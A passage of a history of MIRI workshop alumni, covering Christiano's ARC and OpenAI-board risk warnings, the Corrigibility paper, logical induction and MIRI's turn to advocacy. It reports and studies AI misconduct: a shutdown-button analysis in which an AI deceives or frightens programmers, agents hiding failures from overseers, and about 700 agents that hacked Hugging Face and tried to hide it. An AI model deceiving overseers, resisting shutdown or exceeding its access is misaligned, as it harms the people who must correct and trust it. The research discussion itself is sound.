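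None of the seven workshops was about learning from human comparisons, and the 2017 paper followed the same basic approach as work that Riad Akrour and colleagues had published in 2012. Amodei, an author of the first two papers, attended none of the workshops. Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, attended a MIRI workshop on machine learning, but not until April 2017. At most, the early workshops may have helped some of these people get to know each other or take AI safety seriously.

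Leike and Hilton returned to MIRI for a workshop in 2015. Leike wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning at the Australian National University and was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when the preferences paper came out. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and from July 2023 co-led its team working on how to control AI much more capable than humans. In May 2024 he resigned, saying publicly that safety had come second to products, and moved to Anthropic. Hilton went from mathematics at Leeds to OpenAI and then to ARC, where he is vice-president of research. Stiennon was the first author of the 2020 paper and helped extend the method to summarising whole books in 2021.

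Other participants also moved toward machine-learning alignment, though they didn't work on these papers. Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a nonprofit that ran experiments on breaking hard questions into pieces small enough for people to answer separately, an idea close to Christiano's. Ought also built Elicit, an AI research assistant that became a separate company in 2023. Steinhardt became a professor of statistics at Berkeley and in 2024 co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

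Kumar stayed close to logic for longer. He worked on software that comes with a proof that it is correct, and in April 2016 he attended a MIRI workshop on self-reference and formal verification. He later joined DeepMind, where he co-wrote a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation. This happens when a system learns the wrong goal even though its training rewarded the right behaviour, and then pursues that goal competently in new situations.

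### From OpenAI to ARC and government

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to do more theoretical work and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In RLHF, people can reward only what they can see, and he addressed this weakness with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in ARC's first major report. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief takes the diamond and holds a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know this, but people who judge it by the camera image will reward it for reporting that the diamond is safe. The report was about how to train an AI to reveal what it knows in such cases.

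An ARC team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and gave his reasons in *Returning to ARC*. He estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. An AI might learn to seek reward and avoid getting caught, and training it on its detected failures could then make it better at hiding them. ARC's work is meant as a backup for that case. The plan is to explain mechanically why a trained network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict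 its behaviour in new situations, and then train it to behave well there too.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one side of a table, someone can eventually work out why and predict the effect without running the simulation. Nobody can do this for a large language model. Researchers can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they can't predict the rate by analysing the network. The second assumption is that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network, so a computer could search for them automatically. Christiano gives this less than even odds.

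So far ARC has worked on much simpler cases. It has run a public contest to improve its methods for small networks with random connection strengths. The aim is to estimate a network's average output from its structure, at least as efficiently as by running it on many sample inputs. This somewhat resembles the aim of workshop participants, who wanted to assign reasonable probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

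Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the overall risk of an AI takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Christiano still agrees with most of his 2016 argument, and thinks his description of prosaic AI fits the systems of 2026 well. But he thinks he put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding, which he now believes should make up most alignment research. That brings him a little closer to MIRI's old position, though he wants to understand the networks people actually build.

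### The OpenAI board and the warnings of late 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. He stressed that these were subjective estimates and did not come from a precise model.

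His main worry was that AI systems might soon do all the work of AI research. Better systems would then produce still better ones, possibly making almost a decade of progress in six months. Developers were also training AI agents to get as much reward as they could, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he thought the company could reduce the risk substantially if it chose to, and he asked outsiders to judge it by results they could verify.

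By November, Christiano was calling for developers to slow down. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, he said they should probably do so immediately, which in practice meant not training bigger and smarter models until they had the means to slow down later if they needed to (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

A few days later he gave an interview as a private citizen (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and higher if developers pressed on without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three at the current pace. His takeover estimate is too rough to compare closely with the 4 per cent he gave in September. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about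 10%*, reported that recent events, including the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, had changed his view.

In the same interview he called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. Otherwise, he argued, if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival might steal its methods and overtake it. He thought fixing the security would take months, possibly a year, and admitted few people shared his view. He believed a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but did not say what anyone at either company thought of the idea.

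## What happened to those who joined MIRI, and to those who went elsewhere?

### Soares takes over

In March 2014 MIRI hired Fallenstein and Soares, its first two full-time researchers from the workshops. In *One Medical expansion of MIRI*, Muehlhauser told supporters that this was when "MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team". MIRI singled out Soares's writing as one of the ways he had been useful at the December 2013 workshop.

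In *Introductions*, Soares counted a dozen papers in his first year or so, half of them with him as main author. Six belonged to MIRI's technical agenda, a set of open problems compiled for a January 2015 conference on the future of AI. When Muehlhauser left to do research at GiveWell, the board unanimously chose Soares to replace him. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser praised Soares's technical ability and strategic thinking. Soares took over on 1 June 2015, less than eighteen months after his first workshop.

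Ten days later, Soares (2015) answered questions from the public in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* He expected his biggest change to be more contact with mainstream academics, though he thought Muehlhauser would probably have moved that way too. He also wanted to expand the research team, which then had three people. He said he would spend less time on mathematics and more on academics and international coordination.

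He defended MIRI's theoretical work by saying that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably made as much diamond as possible. He thought someone had to understand how to do that in principle before it made sense to ask how the theory would help engineers. He accepted that people might manage to build a safe AI without understanding why it worked, but didn't think this likely enough "to bet the universe on it". Christiano soon pursued an approach that relied on roughly that possibility.

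A questioner named Wei, presumably the workshop participant Wei Dai, asked whether MIRI's research might be irrelevant, or even help others build dangerous AI. Soares saw only two ways to a good outcome. Someone could build an AI that was safe and powerful enough to prevent unsafe ones, or the world could coordinate on a very large scale. He thought both were hard, but the first was slightly more promising. He conceded that a good theory of reasoning about unproved mathematics would probably bring advanced AI sooner, but he would still rather have ten years and solid foundations than twenty years of hacks with safety patched on at the end.

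### An AI that accepts correction

Before he became director, Soares wrote his best-known technical paper, *Corrigibility* (2015), with Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. All four had attended the workshops. The paper is about how to build an AI that does not resist when its programmers try to correct it. Soares and Yudkowsky have since said that it introduced the phrase "AI alignment problem".

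An AI that maximises some goal has a reason to resist correction, because it will achieve less of that goal if anyone changes it or turns it off. The four authors called an AI corrigible if it does at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports them.
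- It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new AI it builds.

They thought penalising deception was the wrong approach, because an AI that wants to mislead people will look for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

They concentrated on a small case, an AI with a shutdown button. It earns points for its ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is in setting the reward. Suppose that the work is worth 10 points and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. For a cost of one point of work, the AI can either deceive them, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Its expected scores are then:

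| Reward for shutting down | Do neither | Deceive the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 55 | 18.1 | 90.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the AI does best by deceiving people so that they leave the button alone, and if it is too high, by frightening them into pressing it, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. The AI has no reason to interfere only when shutting down is worth as much as working. Armstrong had a more general technique for making an AI indifferent to whether it is shut down.

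But an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to build one into its successor. Fallenstein found that Armstrong's agent would also give in to blackmail. MIRI announced the work that October in *New paper* (2014), with an abstract that described even this simple problem as "wide-open".

### Fallenstein, Taylor and logical induction

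Taylor joined MIRI's research team in August 2015, and LaVictoire and Critch became research fellows at about the same time. The three of them and Yudkowsky wrote MIRI's 2016 list of research areas for machine-learning systems.

Fallenstein kept working on self-reference. In a 2015 paper with Taylor and Christiano, she described reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about what a program will probably do, even when the program can consult the oracle itself. Such a program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. This resembles the probabilities from the first workshop, which also avoided a paradox by loosening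 the requirements at the boundary.

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles to describe agents that can learn to predict one another even though each is as complicated as the others. Fallenstein also worked with Kumar, another participant in the Oxford workshop, on self-reference in software that checks proofs.

Taylor's best-known solo work at MIRI was on quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by how well each is expected to achieve a given goal, and picks at random from, for example, the top tenth. In that case, no action is more than ten times as likely as it was in the original range. A system that always took the top-ranked action might instead choose a disastrous one that people would almost never take.

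MIRI's main mathematical result of these years was "Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor. Garrabrant, whom MIRI's *Our Team* names as primary author, had not attended the early workshops, but the paper addressed one of their main problems, how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The method works like a betting market:

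1. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement.
2. Each trader is a reasonably fast program that decides every day what to buy and sell at the current prices.
3. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.
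4. To achieve this, the reasoner simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and combines their trades. It then sets each day's prices so that the combined trader cannot make a significant profit.

The market arrives at good beliefs because traders could make money from any lasting pattern that the prices didn't reflect. In Fallenstein's 90 per cent example, if no fast program can determine which numbers have the property, the market's probabilities approach 90 per cent over a long series of such cases. A logical inductor also learns roughly what its own probabilities are. A computer could run it, unlike the system from the first workshop.

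It avoids the difficulty that Demski and Sawin found, but only by staying uncertain about the true Π1 statements that its axioms cannot prove. It is also far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Still, it was concrete progress in one area of MIRI's agenda, and Soares had said in 2015 that he would be thrilled by such progress in any one area.

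Herreshoff was still at Google when he attended a MIRI workshop in late 2016. He had worked there for five years when MIRI hired him and his colleague Sam Eisenstat the following spring (MIRI, 2017). They were MIRI's first new research fellows since 2015.

### Taylor's criticism and MIRI's secrecy

Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and later joined the Median Group, a small research nonprofit. In October 2021 she published a long critical account of her time at MIRI. She wrote that researchers had been told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. She also said colleagues had tried hard to persuade her that human-level AI was coming soon and that talking openly about AI, even in general terms, was dangerous.

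She also criticised MIRI's goal for the research. By her account, Soares often said that "we must create a human emulation" (a working copy of a human mind on a computer) using nanotechnology designed by an AI.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood. He said his best concrete idea had been to make a limited AI safe enough to design such technology. He had not been very confident in it, and did not think the main value of a concrete plan was that it would work. By "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He also praised Taylor's work on quantilizers and said he had found her contributions valuable. He did not discuss secrecy. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his reply in her post.

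MIRI had made the secrecy official in November 2018, when it announced it would keep most new research private by default. It feared that discoveries about making AI safe might also help people build dangerous AI faster. Soares had accepted that drawback in 2015 when he answered Wei's question.

Demski, who worked at MIRI for years under this policy, also criticized it. In *Leaving MIRI seeking funding*, Demski (2024) agreed that some research should be secret, but said that his experience had left him somewhat burned out on secrecy. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but he never knew what. He also thought that secrecy slowed research by cutting off outside feedback, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. Taylor's complaint is harder to attribute to misunderstanding because Demski, who left seven years later,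 also objected to the secrecy.

### From research to a campaign

At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that its newer, mostly private research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. They did not find a replacement they believed in. *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (Duleba 2023) reported that technical research was no longer the top priority and that MIRI had turned to public communication.

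In the same announcement, Soares became president, and Malo Bourgon, until then chief operating officer, became chief executive. Soares described the change as largely a recognition of how things already worked, since Bourgon had run MIRI from day to day for years. His loss of hope was also part of the reason, and he told MIRI's readers that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He thought Bourgon was better placed to use the new political possibilities that growing public concern about AI had opened. Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon could not agree on which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate technical research budget.

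MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that MIRI had adopted the new strategy because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. In 2015, Soares had instead ranked solving alignment above a government halt.

The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that agent foundations research would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it continue as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Demski was left without a job and began asking for donations online. He planned to keep working on tiling agents, and *Understanding Trust* continues that work.

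Some researchers in MIRI's older line of research stayed. MIRI's *Team* page listed Fallenstein and Eisenstat under research in spring 2026. Such pages can be out of date, and an older version still included Demski in December 2024, but by 2026 MIRI had removed Demski and Garrabrant and kept Fallenstein. Fallenstein's entry describes her subject but doesn't mention any recent work.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

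Soares and Yudkowsky published their case for a halt as a book in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. They argue that companies train modern AI systems without understanding the result well enough to choose its goals. They conclude that a system much more capable than humans would pursue goals nobody intended and almost certainly kill everyone in the process. They want an international ban on building such a system.

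The book's title makes a broader claim than its argument, which is mostly about AI built with methods like today's. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris (2025) was quite sympathetic to the narrower claim but objected that the book often shifts to the broader one. To get from the narrower claim to the broader one, the book would have to show that nobody will develop better methods first.

In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and argued that it depends on a sudden explosion in AI's abilities. If AI improves gradually, she wrote, researchers can study systems almost as capable as the dangerous ones and learn from their failures. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Collier agreed in a comment that she had overstated the point, but maintained that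 the story only makes sense if the first dangerous AI is radically different from earlier systems.

Soares and Yudkowsky answer that even gradual progress must at some point cross the line between AIs that would fail if they turned on people and AIs that would succeed. Nobody can safely test a method past that line, so it has to work there the first time. This is a good reply to the claim that the argument needs an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't settle how much researchers could learn just before the line. That depends on how similar the systems on either side are. Yudkowsky had raised the same worry in the October 2013 conversation.

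Soares was still MIRI's president in October 2026, when *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported on a podcast interview with him. He put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50 per cent, but did not think the outcome inevitable. He wanted governments to treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious as nuclear weapons, and said he could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres that had a real chance of creating one. He took some hope from an incident that July, in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and often tried to hide it. He thought it let the public see part of what he had been warning about, apparently without lasting harm.

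### Those who went elsewhere

Critch left MIRI but stayed in AI safety. In 2017 he helped found the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, and he worked at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He continued to study programs that read each other's source code, and published a paper on them in 2022 with Michael Dennis and the centre's director, Stuart Russell. That year he also co-founded a company, Encultured AI. Armstrong left Oxford and co-founded the company Aligned AI.

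LaVictoire went from MIRI to machine-learning jobs in industry. In spring 2026, MIRI's staff page no longer listed Herreshoff and had no information about where he went. Less is known about Bárász. When MIRI hired Herreshoff in 2017, it mentioned Bárász only as one of the four people at the first workshop.

Several of the academics returned to their own subjects. Baez wrote about the December 2013 workshop on his blog, but his main work remained in mathematical physics and category theory. Hahn became a topologist, and in 2023 he and three co-authors disproved the telescope conjecture, a decades-old problem in the field. Campbell-Moore stayed closest to the workshops' subject with her doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, "Self-Referential Probability".

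| Participant | Field | Academic posts after the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Will Sawin | Number theory and algebraic geometry | Columbia, then Princeton |
| Jeremy Hahn | Topology | MIT |
| John Baez | Mathematical physics and category theory | UC Riverside, where he already worked |
| Kenny Easwaran | Philosophy of probability and decision theory | Texas A&M, then UC Irvine |
| Catrin Campbell-Moore | Logic and philosophy of probability | Bristol |
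| Gregory Wheeler | Philosophy of probability and rational choice | Frankfurt School of Finance & Management |
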